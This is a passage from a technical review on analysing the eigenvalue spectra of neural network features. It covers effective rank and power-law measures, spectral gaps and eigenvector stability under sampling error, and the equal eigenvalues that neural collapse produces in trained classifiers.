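| MIT67 (indoor scenes) | 0.708 | −0.667 |

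The main text of both papers gives −0.922 for both groups on STL-10. This is probably a copying error, because a negative correlation below 1 would contradict the hypothesis, and the preprint's figure caption gives 0.493.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, since many of the data points come from layers of the same nine networks. Deeper layers had both better accuracy and an α closer to 1, so depth alone could produce much of the pattern. However, Agrawal and colleagues also varied the training settings of one self-supervised method, Barlow Twins, and found that α at the network's output tracked accuracy. This test compared separately trained networks at the same layer, so depth can't explain the result.

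They also explain that α can't be sufficient, because randomly reassigning the feature vectors among the images leaves the spectrum unchanged but destroys the link between features and labels. The same argument applies to every measure in this section.

Yerxa, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Coding of Natural Images using Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations*, compared six self-supervised ResNet-50s, including one trained with their own method, MMCR:

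| Method | Participation ratio | α |
|---|---|---|
| MMCR | 279 | 1.04 |
| Barlow Twins | 252 | 1.21 |
| BYOL | 248 | 1.35 |
| SwAV | 164 | 1.15 |
| MoCo | 148 | 1.44 |
| SimCLR | 125 | 1.34 |

BYOL's spectrum is less concentrated than SwAV's by participation ratio but more concentrated by α. The three models with α nearest 1 (MMCR, SwAV and Barlow Twins) did best on two unfamiliar datasets, of flowers and textures. On a third, of food, BYOL scored 70.6% and Barlow Twins 69.8%. Six models are too few to show which measure better predicts performance on unfamiliar datasets.

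### What later tests confirmed and limited

Arputharaj and colleagues ran a much larger test on 260 vision models and six datasets. They used Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and run from −1 to 1. Across all models, the correlation between RankMe and the accuracy of a linear classifier was only 0.09 to 0.46. Within single architecture families, it was much stronger and was significant in 23 of 24 combinations of family and dataset. In the RegNet family, for example, it ranged from 0.70 to 0.94.

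The number of features is a serious confounder in this apparent support for RankMe within a family. Larger models often have more features, which raises RankMe, and they are often more accurate for other reasons. Dividing RankMe by the number of features left only one of the 24 correlations significantly positive and eight significantly negative. Division may overcorrect, but the raw correlations are poor evidence that an evenly spread spectrum improves accuracy.

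Among the 32 self-supervised models, the stable rank Σλ / λ₁ was the covariance measure most consistently correlated with accuracy, with positive correlations of 0.37 to 0.89 across all six datasets. This stable rank is the inverse of the top-component share, so models with a less dominant first direction tended to be more accurate. Among the 209 supervised models, the correlation was inconsistent: significantly positive on two datasets and significantly negative on one.

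The claim about α fared worst. The Goldilocks hypothesis predicts that accuracy rises as α approaches 1, but among models with α below 1, those with a smaller α were more accurate on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places-365, with correlations of −0.54, −0.35 and −0.32. Garrido and colleagues had already failed to find a peak at 1 in their models. A value near 1 is therefore not a general sign of good features, though α may still help to choose among runs of one method, as in the Barlow Twins experiments.

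Other recent work shows RankMe rising while performance falls. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) trains 30 combinations of image and text encoders to match pictures with captions. As the text encoders grew, the RankMe of the image embeddings rose substantially, but accuracy on new tasks without further training rose and then declined. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, effective rank rose even as a known property of the input became harder to read from the features.

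Researchers still use RankMe where labels are scarce. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses it to compare models of tissue images at different magnifications, citing strong correlations with accuracy in earlier pathology studies. RankMe is a reasonable check for severe loss of dimensions, but a higher score doesn't establish that the extra directions contain anything useful, because noise also raises it.

### Smooth decay or a few outliers

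Very different spectra can have almost the same summary numbers. Suppose a spectrum has ten eigenvalues, each 40% of the one before (0.60, 0.24, 0.096, ...). Its participation ratio is 2.3 and its effective rank is 3.1. A second spectrum, with two eigenvalues of 0.46 and eight of 0.01, has values of 2.4 and 3.0. In the first, every eigenvalue is clearly separated from the next and there is no natural cutoff. The second has an obvious break after two directions, with tied eigenvalues on each side of it.

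These measures sum contributions from all the eigenvalues, so many different spectra can give the same value. Adding a second measure helps only partly. The top-component share distinguishes the two spectra above, at 60% and 46%, but it would not distinguish the smooth spectrum from one with a single eigenvalue of 0.60 and nine equal smaller ones. The smooth spectrum has an effective rank of 3.1, while the other would have 4.7.

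The ambiguity persists at realistic sizes. For 768 eigenvalues that fall as 1/i, the participation ratio is about 32. A spectrum with one eigenvalue holding 17.5% of the variance and 767 equal, smaller ones has the same participation ratio. The effective ranks of the two spectra are about 152 and 381, but without a plot a reader couldn't tell whether the larger value came from a slower decay or from an outlier above a flat remainder.

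Fitting the exponent α assumes a smooth decay, so it does not solve the problem. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) fits CIFAR-10 features only from the 11th to the 200th eigenvalue, because in trained networks the leading eigenvalues carry the means of the ten classes and would otherwise dominate the fit. For raw pixels, a power law fits that range closely, with α = 1.35 and R² = 0.999. Even so, according to the paper, exponents can be compared only when they are fitted over the same range.

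Many spectra do not follow a single power law. Garrido and colleagues found that a power law fit healthy embeddings well but fit collapsed ones poorly, missing even the initial plateau of large singular values. Arputharaj and colleagues show real spectra of about 1,000 features that stay fairly flat over most of their length and then drop sharply. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) cites a reanalysis which found that even the mouse data behind the interest in α = 1 fit a broken power law, with different slopes in different ranges, better than a single one.

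In *Reading Between the Layers*, the R² of the fit was more informative about the quality of a text model's layers than the slope α, since a low R² reveals bumps, kinks or plateaus. Any published α should therefore come with its fitting range, its R² and a plot of the eigenvalues on logarithmic axes, where outliers and bends are easy to see.

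## Relative spectral gaps and the stability of eigenvectors

How much an eigenvector would change if it were computed from different images depends on the gap between its eigenvalue and the neighbouring ones, relative to the error in the covariance matrix. Summary measures such as the effective rank can't show how stable an individual eigenvector is.

### Relative gaps

The relative spectral gap after the kth eigenvalue is the drop to the next one, as a fraction of the kth:

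$$g_k=\frac{\lambda_k-\lambda_{k+1}}{\lambda_k}$$

A gap near 0 means that the two eigenvalues are near-degenerate, and a gap near 1 means that the next eigenvalue is tiny by comparison. (The "spectral gap" of an attention matrix is a different quantity.)

A variant divides by λ1 instead of λk. Here are both versions for the invented spectrum that begins 49.6, 49.4:

| k | λk | Gap divided by λk | Gap divided by λ1 |
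|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 49.4 | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 71% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 75% | 0.1% |

Both versions show a tiny gap after the first eigenvalue and a very large one after the second. This pattern means that the plane spanned by the first two eigenvectors is stable, but the axes within it are arbitrary. Noise can hardly tilt the plane towards the third direction, which has only 1.4% as much variance as the second. Trained classifiers can show the same pattern with more directions, because neural collapse makes several leading eigenvalues equal.

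The two versions give different relative gaps for the third eigenvalue. The fourth eigenvalue is 71% smaller than the third, but the difference is only 1% of λ1. Sampling error is smaller in directions with less variance, so g_k is usually the better measure. Rounding error can be similar in size in every direction, and then the variant is more relevant.

The minimum gap among the top k eigenvalues is the smallest of g_1, ..., g_(k−1). A small value indicates a near-tie but not which eigenvalues are nearly tied. The minimum cannot increase as k grows, so comparisons between layers or datasets need to use the same k.

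### The Davis–Kahan theorem

Suppose that two features have true variances λ1 and λ2 and no true covariance, and that sampling error adds ε to both off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix. The leading eigenvector then turns by an angle θ, where

$$\tan 2\theta=\frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}$$

Only the difference in variance distinguishes one principal axis from another, so the effect of an error depends on its size relative to that difference. Suppose a 2×2 covariance matrix is diagonal and an error adds 0.3 to both off-diagonal entries. The leading eigenvector turns by 1.9 degrees if the eigenvalues were 10 and 1, but by 36 degrees if they were 10 and 9.8.

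The Davis–Kahan theorem extends this to any number of features. Let C be the true covariance matrix and Ĉ the estimate. The operator norm ‖Ĉ − C‖ is the greatest length that the error matrix can give to a vector of length 1. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2015), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a form that needs only the true eigenvalues in the denominator. For the m eigenvectors from the rth to the sth,

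$$\sqrt{\sin^2\theta_1+\dots+\sin^2\theta_m}\;\le\;\frac{2\sqrt{m}\,\lVert\hat C-C\rVert}{\min(\lambda_{r-1}-\lambda_r,\;\lambda_s-\lambda_{s+1})}$$

The θ's are the principal angles, which measure how far the estimated subspace tilts away from the true one. The denominator is the distance from the group's eigenvalues to the nearest eigenvalue outside it. A group that starts with λ1 has no neighbour above, so only the gap below it counts. Gaps inside the group don't appear at all. (The full theorem also allows the Frobenius norm of the error, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, in place of √m times the operator norm when that is smaller.)

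Suppose a spectrum begins 10, 9.8, 1 and the error norm is 0.3. For the first eigenvector alone, the gap is 0.2 and the bound is 2 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 3. No sine can exceed 1, so this bound gives no information. For the first two eigenvectors together, the gap is 8.8 and the bound is 2√2 × 0.3 / 8.8, or about 0.10. The estimated plane therefore lies within about 6 degrees of the true one.

The bound of 3 reflects a real instability in the eigenvector, not just a weakness of the theorem. Shtoff (2026) notes in *The spectral neuron* that an error matrix can move each eigenvalue by at most the norm of the error. An error of norm 0.3 could therefore lower the first eigenvalue to 9.7 and raise the second to 10.1, which would reverse their order and make the leading estimated eigenvector perpendicular to the true one. In general, an error can close a gap of up to twice its norm, and the bound for a single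 eigenvector reaches 1 when the gap is exactly that size.

A large eigenvalue is therefore not enough to determine its eigenvector. The criterion of Dhinagar and colleagues compares an eigenvalue with the sampling error. The eigenvalue 9.8 is more than 30 times the size this criterion requires, but its eigenvector is still undetermined.

### North's rule

A quick estimate of the sampling error comes from climate science, where researchers use PCA to find recurring weather patterns. North, Bell and colleagues (1982), in *Sampling Errors in the Estimation of Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, put the error of an eigenvalue at about

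$$\lambda\sqrt{2/n}$$

where n is the number of independent samples. The factor of 2 comes from the normal distribution: the square of a normal variable with mean zero and variance λ has variance 2λ², so the average of n such squares has standard deviation λ√(2/n). With 1,000 samples the error is about 4.5% of λ. A smaller gap than that is unresolved, and the eigenvectors on either side of it are probably mixtures.

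Measured gaps somewhat above 4.5% aren't safe either, because sampling noise pushes the measured eigenvalues apart. When two features have equal true eigenvalues, 1,000 normally distributed samples give an average measured gap of about 8%, and the gap exceeds 4.5% about 75% of the time. Szwagier and Pennec's 21% threshold for the same number of samples is much safer, since equal eigenvalues would produce a gap that large only about 0.1% of the time.

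The same assumptions give the typical rotation between two neighbouring eigenvectors, in radians, as long as it is small:

$$\theta\approx\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_k\lambda_{k+1}/n}}{\lambda_k-\lambda_{k+1}}$$

With 1,000 samples, that is about 8 degrees for a true gap of 21% and 17 degrees for a true gap of 10%.

The filter eigenvectors of Maennel and colleagues fit the rule. Each group had 1,920 filters, so North's threshold was 3.2%. The gap between the fifth and sixth eigenvalues was 2.8%, and those eigenvectors did mix. The eighth and ninth eigenvectors agreed better between the two groups, but this was probably luck, because the gap between their eigenvalues was only 1.3%.

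Correlated patches and heavy tails both raise the threshold. In the earlier example, 196,000 patches carried as much information as 10,600 independent samples, so the threshold is 1.4% rather than 0.3%. For features that aren't normally distributed, the 2 in the formula becomes the kurtosis minus 1. Kurtosis measures how often extreme values occur and equals 3 for a normal distribution. Along a direction with a kurtosis of 11, the error with 1,000 samples is 10%.

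### A split-and-match test

Resampling the images measures stability directly, without assuming a normal distribution:

1. Split the images at random into two halves, keeping all patches of an image together, and compute a covariance matrix from each half with identical preprocessing. Repeat with many random splits. The bootstrap is an alternative: draw as many images as the dataset holds, with replacement. It keeps the sample size, but only about 63% of the images in each draw are distinct.
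2. Match the eigenvectors. Compute the absolute inner product of every leading eigenvector from one half with every one from the other, then choose the one-to-one pairing with the largest total.
3. Compute the principal angles between the top-k subspaces for each k. If the columns of V_A and V_B are the first k eigenvectors from each half, the singular values of V_AᵀV_B are the cosines of the angles.
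4. Group the eigenvalues. Neighbours belong to the same cluster if the gap between them is unresolved or if their eigenvectors mix across splits.
5. Choose a cut at a gap between clusters, where the principal angles stay small. Interpret an individual axis only if its eigenvalue forms a cluster of its own, and otherwise interpret the cluster's whole subspace.

In step 2, a stable eigenvector has one inner product near 1. If the eigenvector it matches has a different rank, only the order of the two eigenvalues has changed. Several intermediate inner products indicate mixing. In the filter example, the fifth eigenvector's two inner products were 0.86 and −0.36. Their squares add up to 0.87, so 87% of the eigenvector's squared length lay in the other group's plane.

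Mixing can also appear when researchers compare two different matrices. Maennel and colleagues trained 70 networks on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and compared the eigenvectors of the first-layer filters with those of the image patches. Some filter eigenvectors matched one patch eigenvector, while others matched a weighted sum of two. Their definition of alignment allows for this because it requires each eigenspace of one matrix to lie inside an eigenspace of the other but doesn't require individual axes to agree.

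Each half has only half the images, so its eigenvector has a larger error than the full sample's, and the angle between the two halves' eigenvectors reflects both errors. When angles are small, this angle is about twice the full sample's error. For the same reason, half the norm of the difference between the two halves' covariance matrices estimates ‖Ĉ − C‖, which the Davis–Kahan theorem requires but nobody can observe.

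The average squared cosine of the principal angles measures how similar two subspaces are. It is 1 for identical subspaces and about k/d for random ones, where k is the dimension of each subspace and d is the number of features. With 768 features, random subspaces score about 0.013 when k is 10 and 0.65 when k is 500, so a high score is weak evidence that two subspaces are similar when k is large. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score to compare the features of two networks, because a network's axes can rotate without changing the space they span.

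Clusters also need care, because eigenvectors in the same cluster don't always mix with each other. If each of 30 eigenvalues is 4% smaller than the one before, no neighbouring pair is resolved with 1,000 samples, so step 4 puts all 30 in one cluster. But the last eigenvalue is only 31% of the first, and their eigenvectors hardly mix. The large inner products from step 2 lie in a band around the diagonal in this case, whereas they fill a whole block when the eigenvalues are equal.

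### Three measured cases

One published link between a small gap and a failed prediction comes from tabular data, not images. *Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) studies joint-embedding predictive architectures, self-supervised models that take part of an input and predict a learned representation of it. These models can collapse, giving the same output for every input. For a linear version, the paper divides early training into independent modes, each pairing a direction in the data with a direction in the predictor. It then calculates which modes should grow, and the number of growing directions should limit the effective rank of the representation.

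To test this, they trained 804 linear models on three datasets (aloi, helena and jannis), varying the predictor's initial scale, the visible share of the input and the random seed. The Spearman correlation between the predicted number of directions and the effective rank (computed from singular values) was 0.906 on helena and 0.905 on aloi, but only 0.619 on jannis. The assumption of independent modes was violated about equally on helena and jannis, but the minimum relative gap among the ten largest eigenvalues of the input covariance was about fifteen times smaller on jannis. When eigenvalues are that close, even a slight violation can mix the modes.

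De Melo Costa and colleagues are right to present this as a hypothesis, because their hundreds of models cover only three datasets with different gaps. They also argue that near-ties make individual modes harder to identify but leave their number predictable. The evidence for that is mixed, since a cruder count of growing pairs also predicted effective rank less well on jannis (correlation 0.697) than on helena (0.897). Rescaling columns to open or close a gap within one dataset would be a better test.

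Dandi and colleagues measured how many images are needed to estimate an eigenvector, using convolutional networks that distinguish animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. They built these networks one layer at a time, without gradient-based training. For each layer, they averaged y zzᵀ over all images and positions, where z is a feature vector and y is the centred label. The resulting matrix resembles a covariance matrix, but its terms are weighted by the labels and its eigenvalues can be negative. They kept the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues had the largest absolute values, then passed the selected features through a random nonlinear map.

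The paper compares reference eigenvectors computed from all 60,000 images with eigenvectors from smaller subsets, averaging over 100 random draws. In both convolutional layers, the squared inner products for eight leading eigenvectors rose sharply once the subsets were large enough, and some eigenvectors needed many more images than others. The rises came near thresholds predicted from the reference data, which the paper treats as order-of-magnitude estimates. In fully connected networks on the same task, the best number of directions to keep increased or stayed the same as the training set grew. How many directions to keep therefore depends on the sample size as well as the layer.

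The convolutional curves don't follow individual eigenvectors, because the paper sorts the eight inner products from largest to smallest in every draw. Its fully connected experiment does follow them. Sorting keeps a change in rank from being mistaken for instability in the eigenvectors. For example, eigenvalues of 10 and −9.8 can easily trade ranks when ordered by absolute value, but their eigenvectors don't mix, because the eigenvalues are 19.8 apart. Matching the eigenvectors would prevent the same mistake and still follow each one.

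The subsets also come from the same 60,000 images as the reference, so agreement must reach 1 at full size. By the usual sampling formulas, the angle for a subset of 30,000 is about 1.7 times smaller than for an independent sample of that size. The overlap has little effect for subsets below about 6,000 images, so it can't explain rises at small sample sizes.

Dhinagar and colleagues studied much smaller samples. They trained networks on 5% to 100% of 3,654 training scans to recognise Alzheimer's disease, stroke and healthy brains. Some networks learned from labelled images alone, and others learned to match images with captions. The researchers expect caption matching to preserve spectral gaps when data are scarce. The table gives the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance, which they call effective rank, and the AUC, an accuracy measure that is 0.5 for guessing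 and 1 for perfect ranking. DCFormer is an encoder that combines convolution with attention.

| Network | Components, 5% of scans | Components, all scans | AUC, 5% of scans | AUC, all scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCFormer with captions | 122 | 3 | 0.521 | 0.917 |
| DCFormer, images only | 1 | 2 | 0.865 | 0.947 |
| Convolutional with captions | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.528 | 0.936 |
| Convolutional, images only | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.774 | 0.929 |

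The paper attributes the rise from 3 to 122 components to sampling noise that fills the tail of the spectrum, but only one of the four networks shows this rise. With both 25% and 35% of the scans, that network needed 63.5 components on average, with a spread of about 62. This suggests that some runs needed one or two components and others about 125, rather than a gradual change. At 5%, the network also did little better than guessing, so its flat spectrum may reflect a failure to learn. That can't be the whole explanation, because the convolutional network with captions did almost as badly without a flat spectrum.

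They also measured rotation on handwritten digits with randomly coloured backgrounds. Networks trained on 0.5% to 2% of the 60,000 images had embedding subspaces that differed from those of networks trained on all of them, and the difference was much smaller for networks trained with captions. The more stable eigenvectors did not make these classifiers more accurate. The image-only network had the higher AUC at every training-set size (0.991 against 0.956 at the smallest), and on the brain scans the image-only networks had the higher AUC in 13 of 14 comparisons.

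In this experiment, each training size produced a different network, so the rotation includes changes in what the networks learned. Computing the covariance from more test images wouldn't remove that part of the rotation. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test the Davis–Kahan theorem, which compares a fixed covariance matrix with an estimate of it.

### Limits of the gap as a guide

The Davis–Kahan bound covers the worst error of a given norm, and typical errors rotate eigenvectors less. Suppose two features have true eigenvalues of 10 and 8. With 1,000 normal samples, the error norm is typically about 0.6, so the bound allows a rotation of about 37 degrees, but the typical rotation is about 8 degrees. Adding more features usually raises the error norm and loosens the bound, even if these two eigenvectors rotate no further. A small bound is a useful guarantee, but when the bound is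 large, split-half angles are more informative.

Gaps also depend on the units of the features. Multiplying every feature by the same number leaves g_k unchanged, but rescaling features separately changes it. If two uncorrelated features both have variance 1, doubling the first changes the tied eigenvalues to 4 and 1, a gap of 75%, and every split of the images will now return the same two axes. A learned factor in LayerNorm can make this change. Stable eigenvectors therefore show that the images determine the axes given the scaling, but not that the axes are meaningful, since a camera artefact present throughout a dataset can also produce a very stable eigenvector.

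Power-law spectra often have no natural cut. If λ_i is proportional to i^(−α), then

$$g_k=1-\left(\frac{k}{k+1}\right)^{\alpha}\approx\frac{\alpha}{k}$$

for large k. With α = 1, the gap is 50% after the first eigenvalue, 9% after the tenth and 1% after the hundredth, and none stands out from its neighbours. With 1,000 samples, 21 gaps pass North's threshold, but only three pass the 21% threshold.

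With n independent images, roughly α√(n/2) gaps pass North's threshold, so resolving ten times as many eigenvectors takes a hundred times as many images. For a layer with 768 features and α = 1, resolving all the eigenvectors would take about 1.2 million independent images.

For such a spectrum, k has to be chosen to suit the purpose of the analysis, for example to keep a given share of the variance or reach a given probe accuracy. Noise will mostly mix directions close to the cut, so most principal angles will be small and a few will be large. The full list of angles is therefore more useful than the largest alone. Repeating the analysis with somewhat smaller and larger k shows whether a conclusion depends on those few unstable directions.

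## Equal eigenvalues in trained classifiers

Training a classifier can make eigenvalues nearly equal. Late in training on C classes, the variance of the features entering the final layer tends to spread almost equally over C − 1 directions. Researchers call this state neural collapse.

### The four properties of neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet. Every class in a dataset had the same number of images. Training lasted 300 epochs (passes through the training set) on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets, well past the point where the networks classified nearly all training images correctly. The last-layer features of the training images developed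 four properties:

1. The features of each class gathered at their class mean, so that variation within classes became negligible next to variation between them.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles, with the widest spacing possible. This arrangement is a regular simplex: a triangle for three classes, a tetrahedron for four.
3. The classifier's weight vector for each class became proportional to that class's mean.
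4. The classifier's decision became the same as choosing the class with the nearest mean.

Collapse continues throughout what Papyan and colleagues call the terminal phase of training, which starts when training accuracy reaches 99.9% (99.6% for ImageNet). Test accuracy rose during this phase in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, usually by less than a percentage point. It fell for two of the three ImageNet networks, by 1.0 and 2.7 percentage points.

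### Deriving the spectrum

Let m₁, ..., m_C be the centred class means, each of length 1, with the same angle θ between every pair. They add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum gives

$$0 = C + C(C-1)\cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

With no spread within classes, every image sits exactly at its class mean, and the covariance matrix is the average of m_c m_cᵀ over the classes. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the C × C matrix of inner products between the means, divided by C:

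$$\frac{1}{C}M^\top M = \frac{1}{C-1}\left(I - \frac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right)$$

where the columns of M are the class means and **1** is a vector of ones. This matrix sends **1** to zero and multiplies any vector whose entries sum to zero by 1/(C − 1). The covariance matrix therefore has C − 1 eigenvalues equal to 1/(C − 1), and the rest are zero.

For ten classes, nine eigenvalues are 0.111, and in a layer with 512 features the other 503 are zero. The relative gaps g₁ to g₈ are 0 and g₉ is 1. The effective rank and the participation ratio are both exactly 9.

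The nine-dimensional subspace is meaningful because it contains all the differences between class means and all the directions the classifier uses, but the individual principal components within it are not meaningful. With three classes, for example, the means form a triangle in a plane. One choice of first component gives them the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which looks like a detector for the first class. Turning the axis by 90 degrees gives 0, −0.87 and 0.87, which looks like a contrast between the other two. Both axes have a variance of exactly 0.5, so PCA could return either one.

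The class means themselves are better axes, and the classifier's weights supply them even without labelled images. PCA can't recover them, because its components are perpendicular while the means of ten classes lie 96 degrees apart. At most one component can point along a class mean. (Class means also explain the largest eigenvalues of the loss Hessian in collapsed networks.)

### Class imbalance and similar classes

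The derivation assumes that all classes are the same size. *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) analyses classes of different sizes, using a model that optimises the features directly instead of computing them from images. The features still gather at their class means, but the lengths and angles of those means depend on class size, and smaller classes have longer mean vectors.

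One of their examples has two classes of 50 images and two of 5. A balanced dataset would give three eigenvalues with 33% of the variance each. Their formulas instead imply the following shares:

| Images in the covariance | Between the two large classes | Between the two small classes | Large against small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as in training | 64% | 20% | 16% |
| Equal numbers from each class | 18% | 57% | 24% |

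Drawing equal numbers of images therefore doesn't restore the tie, because the two small classes have longer means, which gives the contrast between them the largest eigenvalue.

In experiments with ResNet-18 on artificially imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the networks approached this geometry much faster than they approached equal spacing. The match worsened as the imbalance grew and was poorer for features than for classifier weights, so the shares are only a rough guide.

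Strong regularisation can remove small classes from the spectrum. For linear networks, *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) shows that the vectors of any class with fewer than N²λ_Wλ_H images shrink to zero, where N is the size of the training set and λ_W and λ_H are the penalties on large weights and large features.

The eigenvalues also become unequal when some classes are more similar than others. Suppose five of ten classes are animals and five are vehicles, and class means have a cosine of 0.2 within each group and −0.36 between groups. The first eigenvalue then accounts for 36% of the variance and the other eight for 8% each. The first component can be interpreted as the difference between animals and vehicles, but the other eight are still arbitrary.

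In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) found that networks learn such broad groups first. On ImageNet, three convolutional networks and a vision transformer came close to their best accuracy on broad categories in early epochs, well before they did on individual classes. The relations between classes faded from the features only in the terminal phase of training. PCA may therefore reveal more about broad categories in a moderately trained classifier than in a fully collapsed one.

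### Incomplete training and narrow layers

Real networks don't reach exact collapse. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, 2023) attributes this to the earlier layers, because the last layers can't freely rearrange features that are far from collapsed. The paper also explains why the spread within classes usually gets closer to its ideal value than the spacing between classes does. The spectrum can therefore drop very clearly after eigenvalue C − 1 while the first C − 1 eigenvalues are still somewhat unequal.

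Vision transformers seem to stop further from neural collapse. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports on a small one trained on MNIST for 800 epochs. Its variation within classes, measured relative to variation between them, levelled off between 0.015 and 0.021 and never reached the study's criterion of 0.01. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reports values of 0.47 to 0.55 on a similar measure for three standard pretrained transformers on ImageNet.

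The split-and-match test can be misleading when eigenvalues are nearly but not exactly equal. When features have collapsed, all images of a class are nearly interchangeable, so two random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set differ mainly in their class counts, by about 1%. If the leading eigenvalues differ by more than a few per cent, the test will find the same axes in both halves, even if those axes arose by chance in one training run. Retraining the network from a different random start is a better test here than resampling images.

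Exact equal spacing of C classes also requires at least C − 1 dimensions, so the 1,000 classes of ImageNet can't form a simplex in the 512 features of a ResNet-18 or the 384 of a ViT-Small. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023) finds that features still gather at their class means in this case, and that the means take positions that maximize the smallest distance between any one class and all the others.

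*Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) describes other geometric figures that replace the simplex. In an orthoplex, for instance, classes sit at both ends of each of d perpendicular axes. If 2d classes of equal size fill these positions, all d eigenvalues are equal, so the spectrum has no drop.

### Earlier layers

*Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) cites evidence of a weaker form of collapse in intermediate layers. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, describe it as advancing with depth. Their definition also allows mutually perpendicular class means. If these means have equal length, subtracting the overall mean turns them into a simplex, so the centred spectrum has the same C − 1 equal eigenvalues.

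They also propose a mechanism based on the pullback metric averaged over the training images. Multiplying a layer's features by the square root of this matrix stretches the directions that affect the output and shrinks the others, which hold much of the variation within classes. In networks that alternate this step with random, untrained nonlinear maps, the features of CIFAR-10 and MNIST images were close to full collapse after 18 layers. Only the stretching step moved the features toward collapse, and the random maps partly reversed its effect.

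In ordinary networks trained from small initial weights, the part of each weight matrix that does a similar stretching accounted for most of the tightening. This supports the mechanism for small initial weights, but is weaker evidence for it in networks with larger ones.

In the vision transformer ViT-Base, Krishna Kumar's collapse measures improved sharply only in the final layers. *TGO-III* (Kapil and Upla, 2026) reports the same pattern in ViT-Small/16. The Fisher ratio, which divides the spread between class means by the spread within classes, was similar across most intermediate blocks and by far the highest in the last one. Ties caused by neural collapse are therefore most likely in the last block or two of a transformer, while near-ties in middle layers probably have other causes.

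### Rank before and after collapse

In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (July 2026), Truong and Phan measured how rank changes as collapse sets in. They trained fully connected networks with five hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST, with cross-entropy loss for 200 epochs and then squared error for another 400. For three networks that differed only in their random seed, they computed spectra from training images at epoch 200 and again when the within-class measure first fell below 0.01, which happened between epochs 335 and 360.

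| Measure | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical rank, epoch 200 | 120 | 138 | 105 |
| Numerical rank, at collapse | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Participation ratio, epoch 200 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Participation ratio, at collapse | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.8 |

The participation ratio, which the paper calls "effective rank", barely changed and stayed near C − 1 = 9, while the numerical rank fell by more than half. The numerical rank counts singular values above one ten-thousandth of the largest, so it includes directions with as little as a hundred-millionth of the leading variance. Truong and Phan conclude that collapse mainly removed a weak tail from a spectrum whose main directions already existed.

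The numbers are consistent with that conclusion, but a participation ratio near 9 doesn't show that nine eigenvalues are equal. If nine directions held all the variance, a ratio of 7.8 would mean that the standard deviation of their eigenvalues was 39% of the mean. For example, nine eigenvalues falling in equal steps from 0.18 to 0.04 would give that ratio, with relative gaps of 9% to 28%.

Longer training didn't make the class means more evenly spaced. In all five networks that Truong and Phan trained, the spacing measure reached its best value at or before the collapse threshold and was 6% to 24% worse by the last epoch.

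The evidence also comes from only three seeds, one architecture and one easy dataset. Training accuracy was already high at epoch 200, so the comparison can't show when the main directions formed. Spectra from the first few epochs would show that.

### A vision transformer whose rank rose

An experiment by Kapil and Upla, published in June 2026, seems to show the opposite. They trained a ViT-Small/16 for 100 epochs on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Effective rank rose in nearly all layers, and the top-component share fell in most of them. The patch and positional embeddings changed little, while the final CLS vectors changed most. Kapil and Upla say the results run contrary to the intuition that training concentrates information in a few directions.

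The two experiments differ in almost every respect that matters for neural collapse:

| | Truong and Phan | Kapil and Upla |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Fully connected, 512 features | ViT-Small/16, 384 features |
| Classes | 10 | 100 |
| Equal eigenvalues at full collapse | 9 | 99 |
| Training | 600 epochs | 100 epochs |
| Images measured | Training | Validation |
| Rows per image | 1 | 197 tokens, or 1 for the final CLS vectors |

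Pooling the tokens explains only part of the disagreement. Neural collapse concerns the vectors that the classifier reads, which in this network are the final CLS vectors. Patch tokens dominate the pooled matrices and can keep varying within each image even when the CLS vectors cluster tightly, so the rising rank of those matrices isn't evidence against collapse. But pooling can't explain why rank rose most in the final CLS vectors, which include no patch tokens.

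The number of classes probably matters more. Full collapse with 100 classes would give an effective rank of 99, which is high for a layer of 384 features, so a network that starts with a more concentrated spectrum has to gain rank to reach it. In the MNIST networks, full collapse would give a rank of only 9, and the participation ratio was already close to that at the first measurement. A rising or steady rank can therefore be a sign of a spectrum approaching C − 1 equal eigenvalues.

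Variation within classes can raise the rank above this target. If 99 equal eigenvalues held 90% of the variance and the other 285 shared the rest equally, the effective rank would be 152 and the participation ratio 122. The entropy-based effective rank used in the transformer study is therefore more sensitive to incomplete collapse than the participation ratio used in the MNIST study.

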